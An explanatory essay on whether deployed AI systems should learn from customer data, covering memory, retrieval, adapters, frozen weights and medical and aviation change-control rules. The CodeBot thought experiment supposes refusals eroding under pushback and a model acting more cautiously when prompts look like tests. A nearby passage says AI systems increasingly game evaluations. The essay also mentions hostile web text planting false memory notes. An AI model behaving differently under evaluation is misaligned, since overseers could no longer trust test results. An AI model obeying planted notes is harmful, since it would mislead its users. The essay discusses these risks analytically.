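# Should Customer Data Change a Deployed AI Model? Control over Inputs and Learning in Use

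## How data from use can change a deployed system

Developers train an AI system and test its behaviour before it enters service. Use then produces operational data, such as questions, documents, corrections, ratings and records of outcomes. This data can change how the system behaves later, and developers, customers and regulators disagree about whether it should. The dispute covers chatbots, medical devices and factory machinery, and much of it depends on where in the system the data ends up.

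For example, a bank's clerks might use a support assistant that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write plausible continuations. When an account holder's card is stolen, the assistant drafts a reply quoting the standard £10 replacement fee, and the clerk types a correction saying that the bank waives the fee after a theft. The developer is the company that trained and supplies the model. The bank is the developer's customer, and the clerk is an end user.

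The model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its responses. In most services the weights don't change after training, and the model is called frozen. The correction can still have lasting effects, because the software around the model can store it. It could stay in the current session, the conversation in which the clerk typed it. It could go into memory, text that the system writes in one session and reads in later ones. Someone could add it to the document store, the bank's own collection of policies and price lists. It could also help train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for this bank alone, or change the weights that all of the developer's customers share.

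| Where the correction goes | Who gets the changed answer | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current session | The clerk, in that conversation | Until the session ends | The clerk, by scrolling up | Correct it again or open a new session |
| Memory | The clerk, or everyone who shares the memory | Until someone deletes or rewrites the note | The clerk or an administrator, as far as the product allows | Delete the note and, in some products, its sources |
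| Document store | Every clerk whose assistant searches it | Until someone edits the document | Anyone at the bank with access | Restore the earlier text |
| The bank's adapter | All end users at the bank | As long as the bank runs the adapter | Nobody can read the rule in it; the bank can test for its effects | Remove the adapter or return to an earlier copy |
| Shared weights | End users of every customer | Until later training overwrites it | Nobody can read the rule in them; tests can detect its effects | The developer restores an earlier version or trains again |

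### Corrections kept as text

A language model works from the text in its context window, which holds instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the surrounding software has added. The clerk's sentence is now part of that text, so the next draft should waive the fee, although the model's weights have not changed. According to *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), text in the context needs no training and works on the very next task, but old and new experience must share the window's limited room, and every addition takes more computation. Text in the context is also short-lived. In Anthropic's service for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, each session starts with a fresh context by default and loses its accumulated state at the end, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Under that default,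 the clerk's draft tomorrow will include the £10 fee again.

Memory exists to get round this, and how many people a note reaches depends on whose memory it is. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, each memory in ChatGPT Business belongs to one account and cannot pass to a colleague, so the clerk at the next desk would still see £10. Anthropic lets whoever builds the agent attach one store of notes per end user, team or project, or a single store to many sessions, and make each store writable or read-only. In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, for example, Anthropic suggests combining an organisation-wide store that agents can only read with personal stores that they can also write to.

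A note is easier to undo in some systems than in others. Anthropic's notes are text files that an administrator can open, and each change creates a version that records who made it and when. Anthropic keeps old versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer, so the bank can replace today's wording with a copy of last week's. ChatGPT's memory is harder to inspect. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the displayed summary may omit details, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. To remove the fee rule, the clerk would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where the rule first came up, and any copy in a file or connected app.

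Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran an experiment close to the clerk's case. All three work for The Memory Company, and the experiment used its memory product. An agent with frozen weights handled 97 simulated requests to a bank's support desk, four times each. Whenever it failed, it received the correct sequence of actions once, after the conversation had ended, and added a rule to memory in the form "when this situation arises, then do that". With Mistral Large, a model that organisations can run on their own machines, success rose from 6.4% of attempts without memory to 17.0% with it. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. When the feedback was only a verdict of right or wrong, Mistral Large's success rate still rose to 10.3%.

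The corrections did not work consistently: when Mistral Large solved a request with their help in one trial, it solved the same request in the next trial only 65% of the time. Tablan and colleagues also acknowledge that a rule broad enough to be useful can be wrongly applied to a situation that only looks similar, as would happen if the assistant applied the clerk's rule to a card that somebody left on a bus. They found little sign of such damage. Mistral Large could handle 13 requests without memory, and it still handled 10 of them with corrections. They attributed the three failures to chance. However, the feedback in the experiment was always right, and a bank cannot guarantee that its clerks' feedback will be.

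Each model also did better when it read the other's notes, and Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's notes. A memory could therefore outlast the model that wrote it. A bank that replaced its model could carry the fee rule over to the new one, whether or not the rule was correct.

The bank might correct its documents instead. The assistant uses them through retrieval, in which software searches the store for passages relevant to the request and copies them into the context window. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of such a store, which Tablan and colleagues later used. It has 698 documents on accounts, cards and fees, along with internal procedures such as how to replace a stolen card. An edit to such a store is available to every clerk at once. Whoever is in charge of the fee policy also checks the edit, while a note in memory may never be checked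 this way. Tablan and colleagues instructed their agent to follow the documents wherever memory conflicted with them.

An edit does not guarantee a right answer, though. Even if a page on stolen cards is correct, the search may miss it or the model may misapply it. In a test that Shi and colleagues ran in early 2026, each request drew on 18.6 documents on average, and the best model resolved about 26% of requests on a single attempt. When the researchers put the necessary documents straight into the context, the best result was still about 40%.

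### Corrections absorbed into weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, selected set of data. The bank, or the developer on its behalf, could collect the clerks' corrections and use them to fine-tune an adapter without changing the shared model. The change would then apply to all the bank's clerks but to nobody outside the bank. OpenAI (2026), in *Enterprise privacy at OpenAI*, promises business customers that only they can use their custom models.

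The fee rule would be stored as small changes to a great many numbers, mixed with the changes from every other correction. Nobody could read it as a sentence any longer, and the bank could look for it only by asking the assistant test questions. Removing the adapter would undo the rule, along with everything else the adapter had learned.

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared keeping an agent's experience as text with training it into the weights. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a financial database, and scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time when it kept nothing from earlier tasks, 49.4% when past attempts stayed in its context, and 51.6% when an adapter was updated as well. Most of the gain therefore came from the text. The adapter seems to have helped in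 a different way. Agents that relied on past attempts often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, and the weight updates helped restore those checks. If that holds for other models, a fact such as a fee belongs in text, while a habit such as looking up the type of card before quoting a fee may be worth training.

In the shared model, one bank's correction would affect people who have never dealt with that bank, including clerks at a competitor that does charge for replacing stolen cards. Only the developer can make or reverse such a change in the model it runs. Tablan and colleagues note that every weight update requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and risks the loss of older abilities. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from its business products. It may train them on content from personal ChatGPT accounts when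 the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

### Levels of learning in use

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems into levels according to what changes:

- A frozen system carries nothing over from one query to the next.
- In-context learning accumulates information within a session and loses it when the session ends.
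- Storage-based learning adds an external store that the system can write to and consult in later sessions. Memory features belong here, and so does retrieval.
- Parameter-based learning changes the system's own parameters, chiefly its weights, in response to what it meets in service.

One product can combine several levels. Storage-based and parameter-based learning can run separately for each user or centrally for all of them.

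"Frozen" here describes the whole system, not just the model. The bank's assistant with memory contains a frozen model, since its weights do not change, but the system is not frozen because its memory can change. The scheme also excludes one-off fine-tuning by a customer and new versions from the developer, because neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience. An adapter that is updated every night with the day's corrections therefore counts as parameter-based learning, but one that the bank trains once on last year's corrections does not.

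Pacchiardi and colleagues also write a system's output as a random draw from p(· | z, x), the probability distribution over possible outputs given the input x and the state z left by past use. The state can include earlier inputs and outputs, memories, the weights and other settings. After each exchange, an update rule produces a new z from the input, the output and any feedback.

Let x be the question "What does a new card cost after a theft?" Before the clerk's correction, the state z₀ might give the answer "£10" a probability of 0.9. Afterwards, a new state z₁ might give "nothing" a probability of 0.95 for the same question. In a frozen system, z stays constant, so the distribution of answers depends only on x. Two replies to the same question may still differ because each is a separate draw, but the clerk's correction affects neither. If each clerk's assistant has a separate memory, each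 has its own z. Two desks can then come to give different answers about the same fee, and a test of the original state doesn't cover the new state at either desk.

### Forgetting and drift

Forgetting happens when training a model on something new makes it worse at something it used to do well. The model uses the same weights for many tasks, so an adapter trained on questions about stolen cards may get worse at answering questions about overdraft charges. Engineers call any loss of performance or safety after an update a regression, and forgetting is one common cause.

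Factories face the same difficulty. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. A model that predicts when machines will need maintenance has to learn each new configuration while staying accurate on the older ones still in production. The machines generate so much data that storing all of it and repeatedly retraining the model is often infeasible. Continual learning methods, which make lasting changes to a system based on what it encounters in use without retraining it from scratch, reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives in the study.

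Drift is a gradual change in the incoming data, or in the correct answers, that makes an unchanged model less accurate. If thieves turn from cards to phone wallets, clerks will ask different questions. If the bank raises the replacement fee from £10 to £12, the correct answer to an old question changes. Stored text can also become outdated. A £10 fee recorded in memory is just as wrong as one learned in the model's weights until somebody edits it.

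### What a system receives, keeps and learns from

Deciding what data a system receives is separate from deciding what data anyone keeps and what the system may learn from, though people often treat these as one decision. Connecting the assistant to the bank's card records determines only what it receives. Someone must still decide whether to keep a copy in a log, and whether that log may be used for memory or training. OpenAI's controls for ChatGPT also separate these decisions. Disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from accessing it in the future but doesn't delete past conversations that used its content. Turning off memory doesn't delete old chats. A temporary chat can use existing memories but doesn't create new ones.

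Confusing memory with training matters most when a developer promises not to train on a customer's data. OpenAI makes that promise by default for ChatGPT Business, which also offers memory. The bank's conversations stay out of the shared weights, but the assistant's answers to a given clerk still change with use. A bank that wants an assistant whose behaviour doesn't change with use has to ask about memory as well as training.

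Four parties can make these decisions: the developer, the customer, the end user and the integrator, which builds the assistant around the developer's model. The bank's own technical staff may do the integrator's job. The integrator builds the connections to the system and the bank decides which of its internal sources to connect, but the clerk can paste in almost anything. OpenAI lets customers on some plans, including ChatGPT Enterprise, set how long it retains their data. The clerk can delete personal memories, and the owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace can delete everyone's by turning the memory feature off. OpenAI may still retain logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

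Who has authority over learning depends on where the system stores what it learns. The developer controls the shared weights, though a customer may be able to refuse the use of its data, and the bank can decide whether to have an adapter at all. The integrator often makes the decision about memory, but sometimes nobody does. Anthropic makes its memory stores writable unless someone sets them to read-only, and warns that hostile text in a prompt or web page could then plant a false note that the model treats as trusted in later sessions.

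### Four positions

Some people think a deployed model should never learn from use, so the clerk's correction should fix only the current reply and leave the model unchanged. Others would let the developer collect such corrections, as long as they reach the clerks only in a tested release, which is a new version that the developer has trained separately and checked. Others think each customer should decide for itself, so the bank could add the correction to its own memory, documents or adapter as long as the effects stay inside the bank. Advocates of continual learning want the system to learn permanently from the correction while it is in service, without waiting for a new release.

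## The case for a model that never learns in use

The main argument against learning in use is that test results continue to apply to a model whose weights don't change. Before giving its clerks a support assistant, a bank might ask the model a thousand questions, count the wrong answers and try to extract account details from it. If the weights never change in service, the results will also describe the model the clerks are using six months later.

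A match between the model tested and the model in use matters more for AI than for ordinary software. An engineer can trace each requirement for a conventional aircraft program to the code that meets it. With a trained model, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, the training process and the weights replace source code, and the requirements specify neither. Most of the evidence that a model is safe therefore comes from testing its behavior. If the weights later change, that evidence describes an earlier version of the model.

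A frozen version also lets customers warn one another about faults. Suppose one bank finds that the version misquotes overdraft charges for student accounts. Every copy has the same fault, so the bank's warning is useful to all the others. If each bank's copy had been learning from its own clerks, the others could not tell whether the warning applied to them. With a frozen version, an investigator can also rerun the logged text through the same weights to look for the cause.

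### The CodeBot argument

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the argument with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Today a developer trains a model M and freezes its weights. An outside evaluator, such as a government's AI safety institute, tests M and reports on it, and users then get M. Suppose instead that CodeBot's weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Users now get M′, then M″ and so on, while the report still describes M.

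CodeBot passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and follows standard guidelines for writing secure code. The essay then imagines three ways six months of learning could make those results out of date.

One risk of learning in use is capability drift. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot learns from those conversations. It can then become better at helping with an attack than it was when evaluators tested it, even though nobody intended this.

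Refusals could also weaken. When CodeBot turns down a request, some users reply that they are security professionals who need the code for their work, and many of them are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot will gradually give way more often when users push back, including those who are lying. According to the essay, this can happen without any attack.

In the third scenario, CodeBot's behaviour comes to depend on whether a prompt looks like a test. Evaluators tend to write formal, systematic prompts, and CodeBot might become more cautious with those than with everyday ones. A new test would then overstate how cautious CodeBot is in everyday use. Testing more often might not help, because CodeBot could learn from the test sessions as well.

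This is a thought experiment, and the essay acknowledges that continual learning at scale has not yet reached the leading models. The first two scenarios have a plausible mechanism, since updates can add knowledge and can also make a model forget its refusals, which are not stored in separate weights. The third scenario is a weaker reason to freeze a model, because a frozen model may also behave differently when tested. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, lists AI systems' growing ability to game their evaluations among the limits of current testing.

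The Oxford Martin essay also argues that learned faults are hard to remove, because nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful pattern from a model's weights. The developer could restore an earlier copy only if it had kept one and somebody had noticed the problem.

If a model kept learning in use, version names would lose their meaning too. A customer can look up what testers found about a numbered release, but a model that changes with every conversation has no obvious point at which it becomes a new version. Documentation written at release would go out of date, and an auditor would need continuing access instead of a single visit.

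### Rules in medicine and aviation

China's medical device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), does not allow a device to learn while it is in clinical use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026). The algorithm must be locked so that identical inputs produce the same results. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the rule to a March 2022 guideline, which requires the developer of a self-learning algorithm to state how the algorithm learns and within what limits. The developer must lock the algorithm once the device is on the market, and may change it only after the NMPA has approved the modification.

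To meet the demand for identical results literally, the developer of a language model would have to freeze the weights and also switch off the randomness in its choice of words.

Chinese manufacturers can still update their devices. A change to the algorithm normally counts as major and goes to the NMPA for review. Retraining the same algorithm on new data counts as major only if performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount, which seems to include improvements. The manufacturer handles smaller changes through its own quality system. Liu and Yu think learning in use would very probably count as a major change, and they contrast this with the United States, where the regulator can approve a plan for future changes.

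Liu and Yu concede that there is little direct public evidence that the NMPA's approach makes devices safer. Their indirect evidence is that many models do worse in clinics than in research, and that few of the systems in the academic literature are approved. That may support careful review before a device goes on sale, but it is little evidence for or against keeping an approved device locked.

Published guidance from aviation regulators in Europe and the United States has no established route to approval for a system that learns in operation. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper to show companies what it expected to require of machine learning. The paper covers only models that are frozen at approval and excludes online learning, in which training continues during service.

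In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a third version of the concept paper for comment and named reinforcement learning and advanced automation among the additions. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, but a developer can finish that training before approval and then freeze the result, so the addition does not by itself mean that EASA would allow learning in flight. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It listed configuration control, keeping track of exactly what is in service, among the evidence it expects.

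Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are jointly writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain AI. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the first version will also cover only frozen models built through supervised learning (training on examples with known answers). In June 2026 the standard was still in development, with a target date of December.

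The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI stays fixed in operation, so its designer can show that it is safe before anyone flies with it. Learning AI keeps changing, so it is impossible to approve each version separately. The designer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe, even when the system learns something inaccurate or something that applies only to unusual conditions. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and suggests that it may need new rules, such as active monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA's objection is that nobody has a method for assuring such systems, so a good enough method could answer it.

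### When users' knowledge goes out of date

Clerks who use an assistant every day learn where it tends to make mistakes. They might find that it is reliable on stolen cards but often wrong about joint accounts, and use that to decide which drafts to check. An update can make that knowledge out of date without anyone telling them.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls a related problem update opacity. It occurs when expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that this undermines people's grounds for relying on a system, because their understanding of it is still based on the earlier version. This can happen even when the new version is better on average.

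For example, suppose the bank's assistant drafts 1,000 replies a week and gets 100 wrong, all of them about joint accounts. The clerks know this, so they check every draft about a joint account, correct the mistakes and send all other drafts unread. A new version then avoids 60 of the old mistakes but gets wrong 40 replies about stolen cards that the old version got right.

| | Old version | New version |
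|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 900 (90%) | 920 (92%) |
| Wrong drafts about joint accounts, which clerks check | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong drafts about stolen cards, which clerks send unread | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong replies that reach account holders | 0 | 40 |

The assistant has improved, but the bank's service has got worse. The accuracy figure doesn't show this because it reflects only the difference between the number of answers an update corrects and the number it makes wrong. On 1,000 questions, a rise from 90% to 92% could mean that the update corrected 20 answers and made none wrong, or that it corrected all 100 wrong answers and made 80 right ones wrong. To find out, the bank would have to run the same questions through both versions and count the answers that went from right to wrong. Here, 40 of the 900 answers that were right before the update became wrong, or about 4.4%.

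The example assumes that the clerks do not adjust. Real clerks would probably hear complaints and start checking the drafts about stolen cards, so the damage would last only until they relearned how the assistant behaved. If the model changed every night, they might never catch up. Ferrario and Hatherley also mention that copies of a system can diverge between sites. If two hospitals' copies learned from different patients, a doctor who moved between them could not safely rely on what she knew about the first copy when using the second.

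Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways that telling users about updates can fail: nobody recorded the relevant information, the user cannot get it in time (a doctor handling an emergency won't read release notes), or it is too technical or detailed to use. Announcing every change would also bury the important ones, so they propose telling each group of users only about changes large enough to affect how much that group should rely on the system.

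Ferrario and Hatherley's argument is conceptual and does not establish how often updates mislead people in practice or how long the effect lasts. It also applies to every update, including those the developer has tested thoroughly. It is therefore a stronger reason to change a model rarely and announce the changes that matter than to rule out learning from use in particular. They reject a complete halt to updates, because conditions change and a fixed model gradually stops fitting them.

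### Changing inputs and lasting faults

One objection to the case for freezing is that the assistant's memory and documents can still change after the test, even if the model doesn't. The effect can be large. In the experiment by Tablan and colleagues, notes in memory more than doubled one frozen model's success rate. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* makes a broader complaint, that evaluators usually test a model's outputs when what matters is the outcome of the whole system, including its access controls, safeguards and the organisation around it. It adds that even a flawless test before release covers only one moment.

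Defenders of freezing can answer that it still makes changes easier to trace. If the bank edits its fee documents and the assistant's answers get worse, the bank can run the same test questions with the old and new documents. If it repeats each question enough times to allow for chance and keeps everything else the same, any difference must come from the edit, and the bank can restore the old text. If the weights had also been changing, the bank would have to separate two possible causes, and it could read the changes to the documents but not the changes to the weights.

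I think that answer is right about the model but incomplete for the system. To keep using the system it tested, a bank would also have to make memory read-only and repeat its tests whenever it edits the documents. The system would still face questions the testers never thought of. The FAA asks designers of learned AI to consider the whole range of conditions a system will meet in its lifetime, and to treat departures from that range in service as a safety matter. If the testers asked only about plastic cards, the bank can learn little from their results about how the system handles questions about phone wallets, even though the model hasn't changed.

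The other objection, which the Oxford Martin essay accepts, is that freezing preserves known faults. A frozen CodeBot lacks information about software libraries released after its training, and it can repeat a mistake that a programmer has already corrected a hundred times. These losses can grow as conditions change.

The usual reply is that people can work around a fault they know about, but this depends on someone having the time and knowledge to check. The clerks in the example caught every mistake about joint accounts because they knew where to look, though they had to make 100 corrections a week. The bank could also put the correct rule in its documents. Relying on people to catch faults is a poor defence in a cockpit, where a pilot may have only seconds to notice that a system is wrong.

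A stronger reply is that the developer can replace the faulty model with a better one, but it then has to decide what to train the replacement on. If no data from use may ever influence a model, the developer must find or write its own examples of the fault, even when the clerks have recorded hundreds of real ones. The FAA's roadmap does allow a designer to record data in service and train an updated version on it, provided that the new version also goes through safety assurance.

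## The case for changing the model only through tested releases

Under this position, a developer may learn from operational data but may not change a model while customers are using it. The bank clerks' corrections can help train the next version, but customers receive that version only after the developer has trained it separately, tested it and kept the means to restore the old one.

### From clerks' corrections to a new version

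The developer first has to collect the corrections, with the bank's permission. A note that the fee is zero after a theft is of little use in training by itself. The developer also needs the account holder's question, the documents the assistant found and the draft the clerk changed, because the fault may be in the search rather than the model. It also needs some drafts that clerks sent unchanged, or it will train the model only on failures.

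The developer then filters the collected data, removing account details, duplicates and mistaken corrections. It also removes rules that hold at only one bank, such as the waived fee, but keeps the habit of asking how the holder lost the card before quoting a fee, which would help every bank. It sets some examples aside for testing, since a model can do well on questions it was trained on without having learned anything general.

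The developer trains a copy of the model while clerks go on using the original, then gives both versions the same test questions. The developer should set the pass mark before seeing any results, and the mark should include a limit on answers that go from right to wrong as well as a minimum overall score. In the earlier example of joint accounts and stolen cards, suppose the new version had to get at least 91% right overall and could make no more than 10 errors on the 900 questions that the old version got right. It scored 92% but made 40 such errors, so the developer would not have released it to the clerks.

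A version that passes can go to a small group first, such as the clerks at one branch. A limited release catches faults that the test questions missed, but only if they are common enough to appear during the trial and someone notices them. If a new fault affects one draft in 1,000, a trial of 500 drafts has about a 39% chance of producing at least one example. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 drafts.

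After the full release, the developer monitors complaints, corrections and accuracy, and goes back to the old version if the new one does badly enough. To do this, it must have kept the old weights and the instructions and software that worked with them. Rollback doesn't recall replies that clerks have already sent or delete false notes that the new version saved to memory, so the old version will keep reading those notes.

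### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has turned this cycle into a formal procedure. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls this procedure the most developed reference point outside the EU. A developer normally needs the FDA's authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so retraining a diagnostic model twice a year might require two applications a year. The developer can instead describe its intended changes and tests in a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes later without applying again.

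The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019 and returned to them in an action plan in January 2021. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, in a law that covers all types of devices. The FDA issued draft guidance on machine learning in April 2023. The final version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), came out in December 2024 and extended the guidance to all AI. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three parts. Plans are optional, and FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a staff briefing from January 2025, explains that a developer may still apply for each change separately.

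The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists the changes the developer intends to make and how often it will make them. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. Retraining on new data to improve accuracy can qualify, and so can accepting images from another make of scanner.

The modification protocol sets out how the developer will make and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance tests and the update itself. Test data should generally come from several sites that didn't supply training data. The developer compares each new version with both the previous one and the original, to guard against small losses that look acceptable individually but add up. If a version misses the preset criteria, the developer records the failure and doesn't release that version. The developer may test again after finding that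 the cause was unrelated to the plan.

In the impact assessment, the developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For example, one change might make a heart monitor slower to raise an alarm, and another might let it accept a noisier sensor. Each change could be safe alone, but together they could cause the monitor to miss emergencies.

Unlike China's regulator, the FDA doesn't rule out learning in use. A developer may propose changes that software makes automatically, even continuously, and the FDA suggests that the developer limit how far they can go. The developer may also propose different changes at different hospitals if it explains which local conditions justify them. FDA staff strongly encourage developers to discuss automatic changes with them before applying. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for governing medical AI after it goes on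 sale, reports that marketed devices are generally locked for now. An automatic update can count as a tested release if the software runs the agreed tests and blocks any version that fails them, but not if the weights change with every patient and the changed model is used on the next patient untested.

Changes under a plan must not change the device's intended use. The FDA illustrates this limit with imaginary devices, including the two in the first and last rows below. The skin example follows *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, in which two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk (2025), summarize the August 2025 text.

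| Device | Change that a plan can cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with detection staying within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Accepting images from more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Adding heat images, or offering the software to patients |
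| Imaging system, sold with an imaging drug, that highlights possible cancers | Faster analysis with no loss of accuracy beyond a set level | Using a different dose of the drug |

In the monitor example, the developer retrains the model to improve detection and finds that it can now also predict instability. The plan contains no test of prediction, so the developer must submit a new application before claiming that the device can do this. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too, and adding a plan to a device already on sale probably does as well. If a developer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

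### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Most of that period came before the final guidance. The first plan in the sample dates from the third quarter of 2023, and use has since grown, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Such counts are approximate, because the FDA's database and the summaries of individual devices did not match for nine of the 34.

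Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to "unidentified barriers". Several features of the plans could put developers off, although nobody has measured how much each one matters. A developer has to foresee its changes when it first applies, and Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues say in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) that this is often impossible for innovative AI devices. They add that a developer's flexibility in practice depends on what the regulator will accept. Some developers may not intend any significant changes, and minor ones need no application. Inexperience seems a less likely explanation, since Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to developers with different levels of experience. Developers without a plan can still release new versions by applying each time, so low uptake doesn't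 mean that they have rejected tested releases.

Outsiders can see only part of the plans that do exist. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the plans they examined disclosed all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The radiology review found that public summaries gave no measures for continuous monitoring and no thresholds at which drift would trigger retraining, so a hospital could learn from them what the developer intended to change but not what would prompt the change.

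### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and when scans are inconclusive a patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve in 2024, together with a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. The research team includes people from IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

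Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). The system combines the two models' results. If any of the extra information is missing, it uses version 1 instead.

The developer had set the endpoints beforehand. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system identifies, had to exceed 30%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the system classifies as negative, had to exceed 80%. The results also had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure compared with version 1. Both versions then assessed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease.

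| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met the endpoints, but both confidence intervals include zero, so the improvement could be due to chance. The two versions disagreed about only 10 patients. The totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones, for a net gain of six correct answers.

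These endpoints protect patients against a large drop in performance but don't require any improvement, so a version slightly worse than the first could have passed. Version 2 also did no better than the first on the hardest cases. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease.

The case is better evidence about testing releases than about learning from use, because IMVARIA trained the new model on the same group of patients as version 1, not on scans that hospitals had sent in since. To test the new model, it reused the 300 patients from the study that had supported version 1's authorisation. This allowed a like-for-like comparison, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it was not an independent validation.

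### Delay and cost

Critics of tested releases point out that a known fault stays in the model until the next version is ready. If clerks correct the same kind of mistake 100 times a week and the developer releases a new version every quarter, they will make about 1,300 corrections before they see any benefit. The wait can be longer in medicine. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that approval has taken more than a year for some AI devices, and that data from that period goes unused.

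A bank can avoid some of the delay by correcting facts such as fees in its documents, so only faults that text can't fix have to wait for training. Releases also needn't be quarterly. Cursor, which makes coding tools, has released new versions of a model as often as every five hours. But a faster schedule leaves less time for a limited release. At the 1,000 drafts a week in the earlier example, the whole bank would need three weeks to produce the 3,000 drafts that would probably reveal a one-in-1,000 fault. A developer with hundreds of customers could collect that many much faster.

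Testing also costs money, and in medicine the expensive part is often establishing the correct answer for each test case. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the Fibresolve test patients, and few developers could obtain that from a new group of patients for every update. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that comparing two versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study each time. The saving depends on reusing the cases, but the more often a developer reuses them, the more its models may become fitted to those particular patients. The FDA asks developers how they will prevent this.

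Repeated applications add to the cost. Carvalho and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, developers had submitted 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices that the FDA had approved through its strictest route, or about 32 each. These figures cover all kinds of devices, so they show the burden that a plan could reduce but don't measure the cost of updating AI.

### Changes learned from other customers

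A tested release can also bring a customer changes it didn't ask for. If most banks waive the fee for replacing a stolen card and their corrections get past the filter, the next version may start promising a free card at a bank that charges £10. The developer's tests could miss this because the new answer is right for most of its customers. Under OpenAI's training rules, such changes are more likely to come from strangers' personal chats than from other banks, and what the model learns from those chats may suit a bank even less.

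Supporters of tested releases answer that customers needn't take a new version immediately. With version pinning, a customer requests a particular version by name and keeps getting that version until the customer chooses another. The bank can run its own questions through the new version, including some about its fees, and switch only when satisfied. It knows its own policies, so it can catch mistakes that the developer can't recognise.

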